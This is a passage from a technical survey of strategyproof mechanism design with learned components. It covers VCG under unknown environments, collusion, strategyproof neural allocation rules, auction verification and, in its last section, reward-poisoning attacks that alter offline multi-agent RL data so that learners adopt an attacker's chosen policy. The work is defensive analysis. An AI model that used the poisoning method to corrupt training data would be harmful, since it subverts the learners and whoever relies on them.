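Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, replace the plans with policies. The environment runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the operator acts, and every agent receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. Write V^π(r) for the expected total of a reward function r over an episode under policy π, bᵢ for the reward function that agent i reports, and B₋ᵢ for the sum of everyone else's reports and the operator's own reward. The operator picks the π that maximises V^π(bᵢ + B₋ᵢ), and agent i pays

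pᵢ = max over π′ of V^π′(B₋ᵢ) − V^π(B₋ᵢ)

If agent i's true reward function is rᵢ, its payoff after the payment is

V^π(rᵢ) − pᵢ = V^π(rᵢ + B₋ᵢ) − max over π′ of V^π′(B₋ᵢ)

Agent i's report does not affect the last term. It affects the first term only through the choice of π, and an honest report makes the operator pick the policy that maximises that term. This holds for any B₋ᵢ, so honesty is optimal whatever the others report.

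The same equation shows how much a lone saboteur loses. Agent i's payoff is the total value of the policy minus an amount the agent cannot influence, so if the others are honest, a lie that lowers the total lowers the liar's payoff equally. When agent 2 forces Y, the total falls from 9 to 7 and agent 2's payoff falls from 0 to −2. However, this protects only the total. As in the second-price auction, an agent can still harm another without losing anything itself. By claiming 6.9 for Y, agent 2 could raise agent 1's payment from 6 to 7.9 with no change in its own payoff. If the operator passed the money on to agent 2, the lie would even be profitable, so the payments have to go to somebody who submits no reports.

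Honest agents never lose by taking part if all rewards are zero or more, as Lyu, Meng and colleagues assume. Without that assumption, an honest agent can lose if the winning plan harms it. Suppose agent 2 loses 1 under X. X still wins, by 8 to 7, and agent 1's payment rises to 7. The operator keeps this money, so agent 2 is not compensated for its loss.

The proof also depends on the operator finding the best policy for the reports it receives. If the operator's policy can fall short of the best total by up to η, an agent may be able to gain up to η by lying. The operator can search only a limited set of policies and truthful reports will still be optimal, as long as the set does not depend on the reports and the operator finds the best policy in it. Training a neural network usually gives no proof that the resulting policy is within η of the best total or is the best in a limited set.

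Only the operator acts in this model, so the theorem does not cover a firm that reports honestly and then uses its own cart to influence the robot.

### Two colluding agents change the outcome for free

Suppose agents 2 and 3 each report 10 for Y and leave their reports for X unchanged. Y now wins 20 to 9. Without agent 2, Y would still have won 10 to 9, and without agent 3, 10 to 8. Neither agent changes the outcome on its own, so both pay 0. Agent 2's payoff rises from 0 to 5 and agent 3's from 1 to 2. Agent 1 loses its surplus of 2, the operator loses the payment of 6, and the total value falls from 9 to 7.

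The mechanism is still strategyproof, because strategyproofness only rules out gains from one agent lying alone. Here, each agent's lie removes the other's payment. Agent 2 has to trust agent 3 to keep the agreement, because if agent 3 reported honestly, Y would still win by 12 to 9 and agent 3 would still get its value of 2 without paying, but agent 2 would have to pay 7.

It could avoid this by registering a second firm under a false name and reporting 10 for Y from each account. The sequential version has the same weakness, since this example is a one-step episode. VCG also does not meet coalition-proof definitions, which require that no group can gain by coordinating its reports.

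### Why prices are hard to learn

The proof assumes that the operator knows how the environment works. If the operator has to learn this from experience, choosing a good policy is easier than computing the right payments. Suppose the robot can turn left or right, and a right turn leads to a choice between dock C and dock D. Turning left is worth 8 to agent 1 and 1 to the others. Turning right is worth nothing to agent 1, while the others get 4 from dock C or 7 from dock D. The best policy is to turn left, and agent 1 should pay 7 − 1 = 6.

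To calculate this price, the operator has to know that dock D is worth 7, although the best policy never goes there. An ordinary learning algorithm explores options that might be best for all the agents together, and soon settles on the left turn. If the algorithm has only tried dock C, the operator will charge agent 1 just 3. With n agents, the operator has to learn the policy it will run and n more that it will never run, each optimal for a world without one of the agents.

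Until the operator has enough data, it has to set prices under uncertainty. A pessimistic estimate takes the lowest value consistent with the data, and an optimistic estimate takes the highest. Suppose dock D could be worth anything from 3 to 10. The pessimistic estimate of what the others could have had is then 4, from dock C, and agent 1 pays 3. The optimistic estimate is 10, so agent 1 pays 9 for something worth 8 and loses by taking part honestly. The price subtracts the value the others get under the chosen policy, so an optimistic estimate of that value lowers the payment and a pessimistic one raises it.

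In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat this as a decision about who pays for the uncertainty. They suggest that the operator should pay when it allocates public goods, whereas a profit-maximising company would prefer to have the agents pay.

An error about what the others could have had does not by itself give agent i a reason to lie, provided that i's own reports played no part in the estimate, because it changes i's payment by the same amount whatever i reports. An error about what a policy delivers to agent i can give i a reason to lie. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that a left turn reaches agent 1's dock only half the time. It then counts an honest report of 8 as 4, computes a total of 5 for the left turn, and turns right to dock D. If agent 1 reports 14 instead, the operator counts 7, turns left and charges 6, which leaves agent 1 with a surplus of 2.

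### Learning from exploration or from records

Lyu, Meng and colleagues give the operator a separate exploration phase, during which agents pay nothing. The operator explores where its model's estimates are least certain, regardless of the agents' rewards, so that it can later evaluate any policy, including those it will never run. It then uses the data to calculate a policy and prices for each round, where a round is one episode.

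Regret here is the cumulative shortfall compared with a VCG mechanism that knew the environment from the start. Exploring for K of T rounds adds regret of order K. The remaining error adds regret of order 1/√K in each later round, or T/√K in total. The total is smallest when K is of order T^(2/3), and the agents' regret, the operator's regret and the welfare regret are then all of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Ordinary online reinforcement learning achieves lower regret, of order √T.

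Lyu, Meng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat a bound of order T^(2/3) on all three measures at once. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) had already proved the same lower bound for repeated choices with no changing state, in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*. Both bounds hold even if all agents are truthful, so the extra loss comes from having to learn the prices rather than from false reports.

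Truthfulness is now only approximate, because an agent can gain up to order T^(2/3) over T rounds by lying. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit is 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. Over eight million rounds, the total rises to 40,000, but the limit per round halves to 0.005. Lyu, Meng and colleagues call this asymptotic truthfulness, because the average gain per round tends to zero. An agent that cares about its total payoff still has a reason to lie if it can find a profitable lie.

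Lyu, Wang and colleagues study an operator that cannot explore and has only K recorded episodes. If the records cover all policies well, the upper bound on the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. The result holds for quite general function classes, provided that the class contains a good approximation to the value function of every policy and that applying a one-step update to any function in the class gives something close to another function in it. If either condition holds only approximately, some error remains however much data the operator has.

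Whether the estimates are optimistic or pessimistic affects how much data this takes. If a lie would lead to a policy that the records hardly cover, an optimistic estimate of what the others get under that policy may make the liar's payment far too low, while a pessimistic estimate can only make it too high. In the bound of Lyu, Wang and colleagues, the records only have to cover policies that follow from an honest report by agent i if this part of the payment is estimated pessimistically, but they also have to cover the policy that results from the lie if it is estimated optimistically.

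### Operation without resets

Both 2022 papers assume that the environment returns to its starting state after every episode. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops this assumption and uses the long-run average reward per round. If the operator knows the model and the bidders submit complete reward functions before the first round, the mechanism is exactly truthful, by the same proof as before.

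When the model is unknown, their algorithm updates its policy at the end of each stretch of rounds, and the stretches grow longer over time. Bidders pay nothing at the start of each stretch, while the system settles into its long-run pattern. To keep gathering information for the prices, the operator considers only policies under which every combination of state and action occurs with a long-run frequency of at least δ. This restriction lowers average welfare by order εn, where n is the number of bidders and a smaller ε requires a smaller δ. It gives bidders no reason to lie, because the operator still looks for the best policy within the restricted set.

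Without resets, a lying bidder might steer the system into a bad region, and the algorithm could need many rounds to get out. Leon and Etesami assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step, with probability at least α. This assumption rules out permanent damage, but it also excludes most physical systems, including any vehicle that needs several steps to cross a warehouse.

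Even where the assumption holds, the bound can be weak. For S states, welfare regret is of order

εTn + α^(−4/3) · δ^(−1/3) · S^(−1/2) · T^(2/3) · n

With 1,000 states and two actions, α can be at most 1/1,000 and δ at most 1/2,000, so the factor multiplying T^(2/3) · n is at least about 4,000. Each bidder's reward is at most 1 per round, so a bound above n per round is useless. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below n per round only after about 60 billion rounds.

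Leon and Etesami state that if T is known, setting ε to order T^(−1/3) reduces the regret to order T^(2/3). This treats δ as a constant. But if one action is always worth 1 and the other 0, taking the worse one with frequency δ loses δ per round, so δ cannot be larger than ε. With δ proportional to ε, their formula gives the lowest regret, of order T^(3/4), when ε is of order T^(−1/4).

For a fixed δ, a bidder's total gain from lying is at most of order T^(2/3). This guarantee is also weaker than the exact version because it requires the other bidders' reports to depend only on the current state and allocation. It doesn't cover cases where another bidder changes its bids in response to earlier rounds.

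| Setting | Truthfulness | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model, with or without resets | Exact | Not applicable | Complete reports in advance; operator finds the optimal policy |
| Repeated choice without states (Kandasamy and colleagues) | Approximate | Regret T^(2/3) | Each agent's values follow a fixed distribution |
| Recorded episodes (Lyu, Wang and colleagues) | Approximate | Error K^(−1/3) | Good coverage; suitable function class |
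| Online, with resets (Lyu, Meng and colleagues) | Approximate | Regret T^(2/3) | Rewards and transitions linear in known features |
| Online, without resets (Leon and Etesami) | Approximate | Regret εT + T^(2/3) for fixed δ | Any state reachable in one step; rivals' strategies fixed over time |

### What a manipulator can achieve on a budget

The welfare bounds for the learned mechanisms assume honest reports, so they do not limit the operator's loss if an agent acts on its remaining incentive to lie. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) proves such a limit for a much simpler game without VCG payments. In this game, a leader repeatedly interacts with one follower, and both have quadratic costs. The leader estimates the follower's type, a private number, from noisy observations of the follower's actions and uses the estimate to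 set incentives.

Under VCG payments, an agent does best when the operator believes the truth, but the follower in this game prefers the leader to hold a false belief. In one of the paper's cases, he wants her to think his type is three times its true value. To mislead her, he must deviate from the action that is best for him in the current round. The budget C_T limits the expected sum of his squared deviations over T rounds, up to a constant factor.

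The leader's worst-case regret is then of order max{log T, min{C_T, T}}. Over a million rounds, it is of order 14 with no manipulation and of order 1,000 with a budget of 1,000. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. The lower bound holds because, if the leader could learn every type accurately, a follower could copy the behaviour of a nearby type that he would prefer her to believe he has. A simple averaging rule achieves the same order, and the leader does not need to know the budget to use it.

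Manipulation can sometimes reduce the leader's regret. Güçlü and colleagues give an example with a biased learning rule whose estimate averages 0.462 times the true type. A small amount of manipulation raises this factor to 0.476 and reduces her regret, but a larger manipulation budget increases her regret again.

As with a lone liar under VCG, the damage here is limited by what the manipulator is willing to give up. But VCG charges the liar for the damage, while the leader in this game has to assume a budget that she cannot enforce. The result also covers only one follower, so it leaves open what happens when several agents manipulate together, which is where VCG's protection fails.

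## Neural allocation rules that are strategyproof by construction or by check

VCG payments require the operator to find the best policy for the reports, which a trained neural network rarely guarantees. A weaker condition is enough when the operator only has to accept or reject each agent's request. The rule must be monotone, meaning that claiming a higher value never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and each accepted agent must pay the lowest value it could have claimed and still been accepted. Designers can build monotonicity into the network, or train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotone.

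### Monotone rules and critical payments

Suppose the warehouse rents out charging points to delivery firms. Each firm states what a charge is worth to it and how many hours it needs, and the operator's rule immediately accepts or rejects the request. The rule currently accepts requests for one hour if the stated value is at least 3, two hours if it is at least 5 and three hours if it is at least 7. A firm that gets a charging point pays the threshold for the hours it requested, called the critical value, whatever value it claimed.

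A firm that needs two hours and values them at 8 pays 5 if it is honest, which leaves a surplus of 3. Claiming a value of 6 or 20 changes nothing, and claiming less than 5 loses the charging point. Asking for three hours raises the payment to 7. Asking for one hour lowers it to 3, but the vehicle leaves without enough charge, and the standard model treats incomplete service as worthless. A firm that values two hours at 4 could win the charging point by claiming 6, but it would pay 5 and lose 1.

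Honesty would stop being optimal if a longer request had a lower threshold. With a threshold of 4 for three hours, the firm that needs two would ask for three and save 1. The rule also has to be monotone in value. If it accepted two-hour requests valued at 5 to 6 or at 9 and above, but none in between, the firm with a value of 8 could claim 5.5, pay 5 and gain 3.

The assumption about incomplete service also matters. If a single hour were worth 7 to the firm, it would do best to ask for one hour and pay 3, for a net gain of 4.

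A rule with badly trained thresholds wastes capacity, but no agent gains by misreporting as long as the rule is monotone and charges critical values.

### From a linear rule to a neural one

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Stein, Ochal and colleagues, 2020) combines critical payments with reinforcement learning. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the provider must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The algorithm estimates the total value of completed tasks if the provider accepts and if it rejects, and accepts if the first estimate is at least as high as the second.

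Let W₁ be the expected value of later tasks if the provider accepts a task worth v, and W₀ their expected value if it rejects the task. Accepting is better when v + W₁ ≥ W₀, so with accurate estimates of W₀ and W₁ the critical value is W₀ − W₁. This is the expected value that later tasks lose when the provider accepts the current one, and a VCG price has the same form. A longer or larger task leaves less room for later ones, so its critical value is higher. The optimal rule is therefore already monotone, provided that a task's report carries no information about later arrivals.

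In the mechanism of Stein and colleagues, the difference is a weighted sum of the task's reported features and the current state of the resources. After every training update, the algorithm corrects any weight with the wrong sign, so a higher value never counts against a task and a longer duration never counts in its favour. The critical value then solves a linear equation. For example, if the highest permitted value is 24 and the difference is 2u − 0.5, where u is the reported value divided by 24, the rule accepts the task when u is at least 0.25, so the price is 0.25 × 24 = 6. Stein and colleagues report welfare typically within 90% of the optimum, and results up to 86% better than fixed prices in specific cases.

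In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) show that a weighted sum cannot represent every useful rule. Their example has four resources and four classes of task. Class A needs r₁ and r₂ together and is worth 24, while class C needs only r₁ and is worth 6. When r₂ is busy, no A task can run, so the provider should accept C. When r₂ is free, C could block an A task, so the provider should often reject C. Class B needs r₃ and r₄, class D needs only r₄, and the two compete in the same way.

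Suppose exactly one of r₂ and r₃ is busy. For every task, a linear rule adds the same weight w₂ if r₂ is busy and the same weight w₃ if r₃ is busy. Accepting C only when r₂ is busy requires w₂ > w₃, but accepting D only when r₃ is busy requires w₃ > w₂, so no linear rule can do both.

An ordinary neural network could represent this rule but might not be monotone. *Reinforcement learning based monotonic policy for online resource allocation* (Mishra and Moustafa, 2023) adds a term to the training reward to encourage monotonicity. Dehghan and colleagues object that this term acts only on reports that occur in training, so the trained policy may violate monotonicity on other reports. They also point out that the payment, a statistic of clustered past reports, need not equal the lowest value that the policy accepts.

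### A network that is monotone for any weights

Dehghan and colleagues use a smooth min-max network, which is nonlinear but monotone however training sets its weights. The program scales each reported quantity to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces duration and demand by 1 minus their scaled values. An increase in any input from the report should then favour acceptance. With duration and demand held fixed, the core of the network computes

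smooth min over k of [ smooth max over h of (aₖₕ + wₖₕ u) ]

where u is the scaled value. The network has several groups of linear units, with k numbering the groups and h the units within each group. The experiments used six groups of six. Every weight on a reported quantity is positive, because the program stores its logarithm and training adjusts that. Weights on the time and on the occupancy of the resources, which the owner does not report, can have either sign.

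The smooth maximum of some numbers is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For 1 and 2 it is 2.31, a little above the ordinary maximum. The smooth minimum applies the same formula to the negated numbers and negates the result, which gives 0.69. Both rise whenever one of their inputs rises, so the output of the whole network rises with every input from the report. The smooth version also lets every unit in a group learn from every example, because it depends on all its inputs, while an ordinary maximum depends only on the largest.

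Correcting signs after each update works for a linear rule but not for an ordinary network, where later layers can reverse the effect of an input. The min-max structure avoids this problem and leaves the effect of occupancy unrestricted, so the network can treat C and D differently when r₂ is busy.

### Computing the payment

The smooth network has no formula for its threshold, as a linear rule does, so the program has to search for it. It holds duration and demand fixed and replaces the reported value with candidate values to find the point where the network's output turns from negative to non-negative.

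Rounding errors matter most near zero, where the decision changes, so the program uses interval arithmetic, which returns a range guaranteed to contain the exact output. A range from −0.03 to −0.01 proves rejection, and one from 0.01 to 0.03 proves acceptance. A range that includes zero, such as −0.01 to 0.02, proves neither, so the program repeats the calculation with more digits. The search keeps one value proved too low and one proved high enough, and halves the gap between them until it is at most τ = 10⁻⁶. This takes 25 halvings if the highest permitted value is 24. The higher of the two final values is a proven upper bound on the threshold.

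These upper bounds can come out in the wrong order. Dehghan and colleagues illustrate this with an exaggerated tolerance of τ = 0.01. One report is for two slots and another is for three, each with one unit of a resource. Their exact thresholds are 5.000 and 5.004, in the right order, but the searches return 5.010 for two slots and 5.004 for three. An owner who needs two slots could then ask for three and save 0.006.

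To prevent this, the program adds τ times the report's rank, which is the duration minus 1 plus the total demand. The two-slot report has rank 2 and the three-slot report has rank 3, so the critical values become

5.010 + 0.01 × 2 = 5.030 and 5.004 + 0.01 × 3 = 5.034

The correction always restores the order because a more demanding report has a rank at least 1 higher, which adds at least τ, while a search can overshoot the exact threshold by at most τ. With the real tolerance, the payments in the main experiment exceed the exact thresholds by at most about 0.00002.

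The mechanism accepts a task if its reported value is at least the corrected number, and charges the owner that same number. If it used the network's own output to accept tasks and the corrected number to charge for them, an honest owner whose value fell between the two would pay more than the service was worth to them.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem of Dehghan and colleagues requires durations and demands to be whole numbers and the accept–reject difference to be monotone. For every feasible report, the search must also either locate the threshold to within the tolerance or prove that no permitted value would be accepted. Under these conditions, the mechanism is strategyproof and individually rational, where individually rational means that an honest owner is never worse off taking part than staying away.

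The proof considers each way an owner could misreport a task. Misreporting only the value does not change the price. Understating duration or demand leaves the task incomplete, so the owner gets nothing and may still have to pay. Overstating either one never lowers the price. If the true request does not fit the free capacity, an overstated one does not fit either.

The guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, so tampering with the training data can't give owners a reason to lie, although it can produce a rule that turns away valuable tasks. But the weights must not depend on the reports of the owners the guarantee covers. If the provider retrains the network on this month's reports and the same owners return next month, they may gain by misreporting now.

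The search fails if the sign is still uncertain at the highest precision, 256 bits. The program then returns an error, and the theorem does not cover that case. Rejecting the task instead would not always be strategyproof, because if the search failed for two slots but succeeded for three, an owner who needs two could get the task accepted by asking for three.

According to the listed settings, the reported experiments used the proven upper bound without the rank correction, so the tested version lacks a step the proof relies on. Without that step, the upper bounds can be out of order by at most τ, so an owner can gain at most about a millionth of a value unit by lying.

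A saboteur who wants to keep others off the chargers can still claim the maximum value, pay the critical value and occupy them. If the network's estimates are accurate, the saboteur pays as much as later users are expected to lose. But the theorem does not require accurate estimates, so it does not limit how much damage a saboteur can do for a given payment.

### Results on five task streams

Dehghan and colleagues trained the network on 8,000 simulated episodes per run, with five runs for each stream of tasks. They measured welfare as a percentage of an offline benchmark computed with all arrivals known in advance. On the stream with classes A to D, the network reached 97.8%, compared with 93.8% for the linear learner and 89.0% for accepting every task that fits. In the benchmark for this stream, the provider can accept fractions of tasks, so it may be impossible for any real rule to reach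 100%.

| Stream | Min-max network, reinforcement learning | Min-max network, best imitation | Linear learner | Best hand-set rule | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two partner pairs | 97.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| Small | 94.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Large | 91.2% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| Continuous | 81.2% | 84.8% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 77.0% |
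| Complementary | 95.3% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 74.1% |

The figures for hand-set rules are inflated because Dehghan and colleagues chose each rule's settings on the episodes used to score it. The imitation column is also inflated because it takes the best of five procedures for each stream. Still, simpler rules clearly do well when the stream has no conflict like the one between C and D. On two streams, the linear learner beats the network trained by reinforcement learning. At least one of the other monotone networks beats that network on every stream except the one with partner pairs. A slope-limited network reaches 94.6% on the large stream.

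The small stream has ten units of capacity, and nearly every task is worth 1 and lasts 11 slots. A single task worth 15 arrives in slot 11. Accepting every task fills all ten units before it arrives, for a total of 10, while keeping one unit free yields 9 + 15 = 24. The min-max network can represent this rule, since it reaches 100% when trained by imitation, but reinforcement learning did not always find it, so the difficulty lies in training.

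Imitation trains the same network to copy a teacher's decisions. The teacher need not be strategyproof, because only the monotone network and its critical payments are deployed. On the stream with partner pairs, copying a hand-written rule took 261 seconds and reached 97.5%, while reinforcement learning took about six and a half hours. The rule itself scored 97.3%, and the 261 seconds do not include the search for it. Copying a planner that simulates future arrivals took 386 seconds and reached 97.3%. All three runs took longer than the linear learner, which needed 51 seconds.

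Honest owners keep little of the gain because the network's payments equal more than 94% of total welfare on this stream, compared with about a third under the linear learner.

Dehghan and colleagues also searched a grid of possible lies. For comparison, they included a network with no monotonicity constraint and one that was monotone only in value. At the worst points in training, these networks made lying profitable in 43% and 29% of the audited states, respectively. After training, the search found no profitable lie for any network. The unconstrained network had learned to accept every feasible task and charge nothing, so there was nothing to gain by lying. The search does not prove that the network monotone only in value is strategyproof, because the grid could have missed a profitable lie.

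### Why a regret penalty is not enough

Auctions with several bidders and items are harder to handle by construction. In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, which learns auctions of any size by penalising the incentive to lie instead of excluding it. One part of the network turns the bids into an allocation and another into payments. For a given set of true valuations v, bidder i's regret is

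regretᵢ(v) = max over b of uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is the bidder's utility by its true valuation, b is any bid it could make, and v₋ᵢ are the other bidders' honest bids. The auction is strategyproof if every bidder's regret is zero for all valuations. Training maximises revenue minus a penalty on estimated regret, averaged over sampled valuations.

Average regret can be small even when regret is large for some valuations. Because training only penalises regret, the learned mechanism may also keep a little of it where that raises revenue. The regret estimate is often too low, because the program searches for the best lie by improving a bid in small steps and can get stuck at one that is better than nearby bids but far from the best.

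Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced this search with an exact solver. Their networks use ReLU units, which output x = max(0, z) for an input z. Given a lower bound l and an upper bound m on z, four linear constraints and a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 describe such a unit exactly:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ mδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force x to equal z when δ is 1, and force x to be 0 and z to be at most 0 when δ is 0. With these constraints for every unit, the search for the best lie becomes a mixed-integer program, which a solver can solve to a proven optimum. The program gets harder to solve as more units can switch between the two cases, so Curry and colleagues trained their networks to have fewer such units. They also replaced RegretNet's softmax function, whose exponentials cannot be written in such a program, with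 a similar piecewise-linear function.

For one or two bidders and two items, the networks had one or two hidden layers of 128 units. The solver averaged 0.03 to 26 seconds per set of valuations. Average certified regret ranged from 0.004 to 0.019, where a bidder could gain at most 2 from the auction, but a few sets of valuations had regret of about 0.1. The step-by-step search found only 53% to 84% as much regret on average. With two bidders, adding a third item increased the solver's time to about 160 seconds per set.

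The highest revenue that any strategyproof auction can earn with one bidder and two items is 0.55. The learned auctions earned between 0.568 and 0.593, which was possible only because they were not fully strategyproof. The revenue of a regret-trained auction is therefore not comparable with that of an exactly strategyproof one.

Each certificate covers only one set of valuations. If regret were below some level on all of 1,000 randomly drawn sets, one could conclude with 95% confidence that regret exceeds that level on fewer than about 0.3% of sets. This result does not give an ε for the whole auction, and it would not hold if rivals' bids came from a different distribution.

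### Checking every bid at once

In an auction for a single item, a solver can check the whole allocation rule. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) does this for bidders whose valuations are correlated. Roger Myerson's auction theory gives the revenue-maximising rule for bidders with independent valuations. That rule scores each bid by the revenue that a sale at that bid contributes and sells to the bidder with the highest score. For a valuation uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a bid of 0.8 scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

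When bidders' valuations are correlated, one bidder's bid changes the others' scores because it carries information about their valuations. A winner who raises her bid can therefore lose the item, which means the rule is no longer monotone. With three or more correlated bidders, even approximating the best strategyproof auction is computationally intractable.

Guo and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to imitate the scoring rule. A network this small tends to reproduce the overall pattern and smooth over the violations. For each bidder i and each other possible winner j, including "nobody", a solver then looks for

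the largest b′ − b such that i wins by bidding b, but j wins if i bids b′ instead

while the other bids can take any values but stay the same in both cases. If the answer is 0 for every pair, or no such bids exist, the rule is monotone. Five bidders require 25 of these programs. The winner's payment is then the lowest bid with which she would still have won, so the auction needs no payment network.

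If a check fails, the bids that break monotonicity can serve as examples for further training. If the network still fails the check, the auction can repair the price when it runs. Suppose the network lets a bidder win with a bid between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.6, but not with one between 0.5 and 0.6. The solver finds that she can lose with bids up to 0.6, so the repair sets her price to at least 0.6, and a bid of 0.45 then loses. This makes the auction strategyproof even if the network is not monotone, but the solver must run at every auction.

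Guo and colleagues compare revenue with an upper bound that may be out of reach for any strategyproof auction. On their main test distributions, their networks fell short of the bound by an average of 0.26% with two bidders, 0.36% with three and 0.87% with five. A second-price auction with the best minimum price fell short by 4.2%, 3.9% and 2.4%. With two bidders, the first trained network always passed the check on ordinary distributions. With three to five bidders, at least six in ten networks passed.

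Two distributions designed to be difficult required further training and repair. On the harder one, the best network that stayed monotone without these steps earned 0.452, while the full procedure earned 0.463, against an upper bound of 0.468. Individual runs in this part of the study took from a few minutes to six hours.

Size remains the main limit. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of RegretNet with two hidden layers of 50 units in its allocation network. It passed the check, but the check took between 21 and 100 minutes with five bidders. Its revenue was 2.8% below the bound, compared with 2.4% for the second-price auction.

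The check is exact in theory, but mixed-integer solvers normally tolerate small numerical errors. Curry and colleagues found differences of about 10⁻⁶ between their networks and the solver's version of them. Dehghan and colleagues rule out such errors with interval arithmetic.

### Why min-max networks lose revenue in auctions

One could also build a single-item auction from min-max networks. Each bidder would get a priority that rises with her own bid and never rises with anyone else's, and the bidder with the highest priority would win. This auction is strategyproof by construction, but Guo and colleagues show that it can perform poorly.

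In their example, bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 at 0, or bidder 1 values it at 0.5 and bidder 2 at a tiny amount ε, with equal probability. A good auction offers the item to bidder 1 at a price of 1 if bidder 2 bids 0 and at 0.5 if bidder 2 bids ε, earning 0.75 on average. With min-max priorities, a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower bidder 1's price, so the auction earns at most about 0.5. In experiments with five bidders, min-max auctions trained to imitate the scoring rule fell 3.4% short of the upper bound, which was worse than the second-price auction.

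The charging mechanism doesn't have this problem because requests arrive one at a time. Its network only has to be monotone in the current owner's report, and earlier reports affect the decision through occupancy, which the network can use without restriction. In the auction, bidders compete simultaneously, so guaranteeing monotonicity this way also restricts how one bidder's price can depend on the others' bids.

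### Verification by logic and by proof assistants

Computer scientists have developed more general methods for hand-written rules. Strategy Logic is a formal language for statements such as "for every strategy of the others, this agent has a strategy that achieves its goal". Munyque Mittelmann, Bastien Maubert, Aniello Murano and Laurent Perrussel use a version with numerical values to express properties of mechanisms, including strategyproofness. If the mechanism has finitely many states and reports, an algorithm called a model checker can decide whether such a property holds. The same language can describe mechanisms with several rounds. But the number of cases grows quickly. Five bidders with 100 possible bids each have 10 billion possible combinations.

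A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The proof can cover any number of bidders and any bids, but somebody has to supply it. Gilles Barthe and colleagues verify mechanisms written as programs by comparing two runs, one where an agent reports honestly and one where it reports something else. Their tool has to prove that the agent's utility is at least as high in the honest run.

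The thousands of weights in a trained network are hard to reason about directly, but a proof about a min-max network can rely on its structure instead. A proof assistant could check once that monotonicity and critical payments imply strategyproofness, and the result would apply to every network with this structure.

### When to use which, and what neither covers

Strategyproofness by construction suits yes-or-no decisions about requests that arrive one by one, especially if the provider retrains often, because the guarantee holds for any weights. The linear rule is worth trying before training a network because it is faster and sometimes better. Checking suits auctions in which bids interact and a small network is enough, but the designer has to repeat the check every time the network changes. If the network is too large to check for all bids, certificates for sampled valuations can reveal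 problems but do not prove strategyproofness.

Both approaches cover only one agent lying alone. In the auction with prices of 1 and 0.5, suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 at 0. If bidder 2 bids ε, bidder 1's price falls from 1 to 0.5, and bidder 2 still pays nothing. The two can share the gain of 0.5. Bidder 1 can also get the lower price without a partner if she can enter under a second name and take bidder 2's place.

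In the charging mechanism, a firm with several vehicles could use one request to change the price of the others. Suppose the firm spends 2 to occupy a resource, and this lowers the critical value for each of its next three tasks from 5 to 1. The firm saves 12 on those tasks, for a net gain of 10. The theorem of Dehghan and colleagues excludes this by assuming that each owner takes part only once.

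Dehghan and colleagues also assume that the provider observes when a task arrives. An owner who can wait may do better by hiding the task for a while. For example, if the price is 5 when the chargers are nearly full and 3 an hour later, the owner saves 2 by waiting. They plan to address this by having the provider commit to some decisions in advance.

Guarantees are weaker so far for agents who take part in more than one round. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) studies allocation over many rounds. Under its payment rule, honesty is optimal whatever the others report, but only for agents who care only about the current round. For agents who plan ahead, honesty is an equilibrium under further conditions, so it is guaranteed to be an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too.

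## Limiting the influence of corrupted training data

Critical payments and VCG prices address agents who misstate their own preferences, but not an attacker who edits the data before training. Provable guarantees against such an attacker can come from robust estimation, which limits the error that a given fraction of altered samples can cause, or from differential privacy, which limits how much a given number of altered samples can raise the probability of any outcome.

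### Altered rewards can create a false equilibrium

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that each compute a policy from the same fixed record of past play. An attacker changes the rewards in this record beforehand to get the learners to adopt a joint policy of its choice. If the record covers every joint action and rewards can vary widely enough, the attacker can make this policy a dominant-strategy equilibrium of every game consistent with the altered data. Each learner then expects the highest reward from following its part of the policy, whatever the others do, even if the policy is not an equilibrium of the real game.

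The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learners use, only that they avoid any action that is always worse than some other action. Checking that the learned policies form an equilibrium would not reveal the attack, because the check would use the same altered rewards.

Attacking the learners together can also require less change to the data than attacking them one at a time. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two learners choose between actions 1 and 2. Both get 3 if they both choose 1, and both get 0 if they both choose 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets 1 and the other gets 2. Action 1 is better whatever the other learner does, so an attacker who wants both learners to choose it doesn't have to change anything. An attacker using a method designed for single learners ignores the other learner's action and sees only rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1 and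 of 2 and 0 for action 2. That attacker has to alter some of the rewards to make action 1 clearly better.

Wu and colleagues penalize the attacker for the total change in rewards but do not limit the number of records it can alter. A defence needs a limit of this kind, because an attacker who can rewrite all the data can replace it with data from a different game.

### Learning from partly corrupted comparisons

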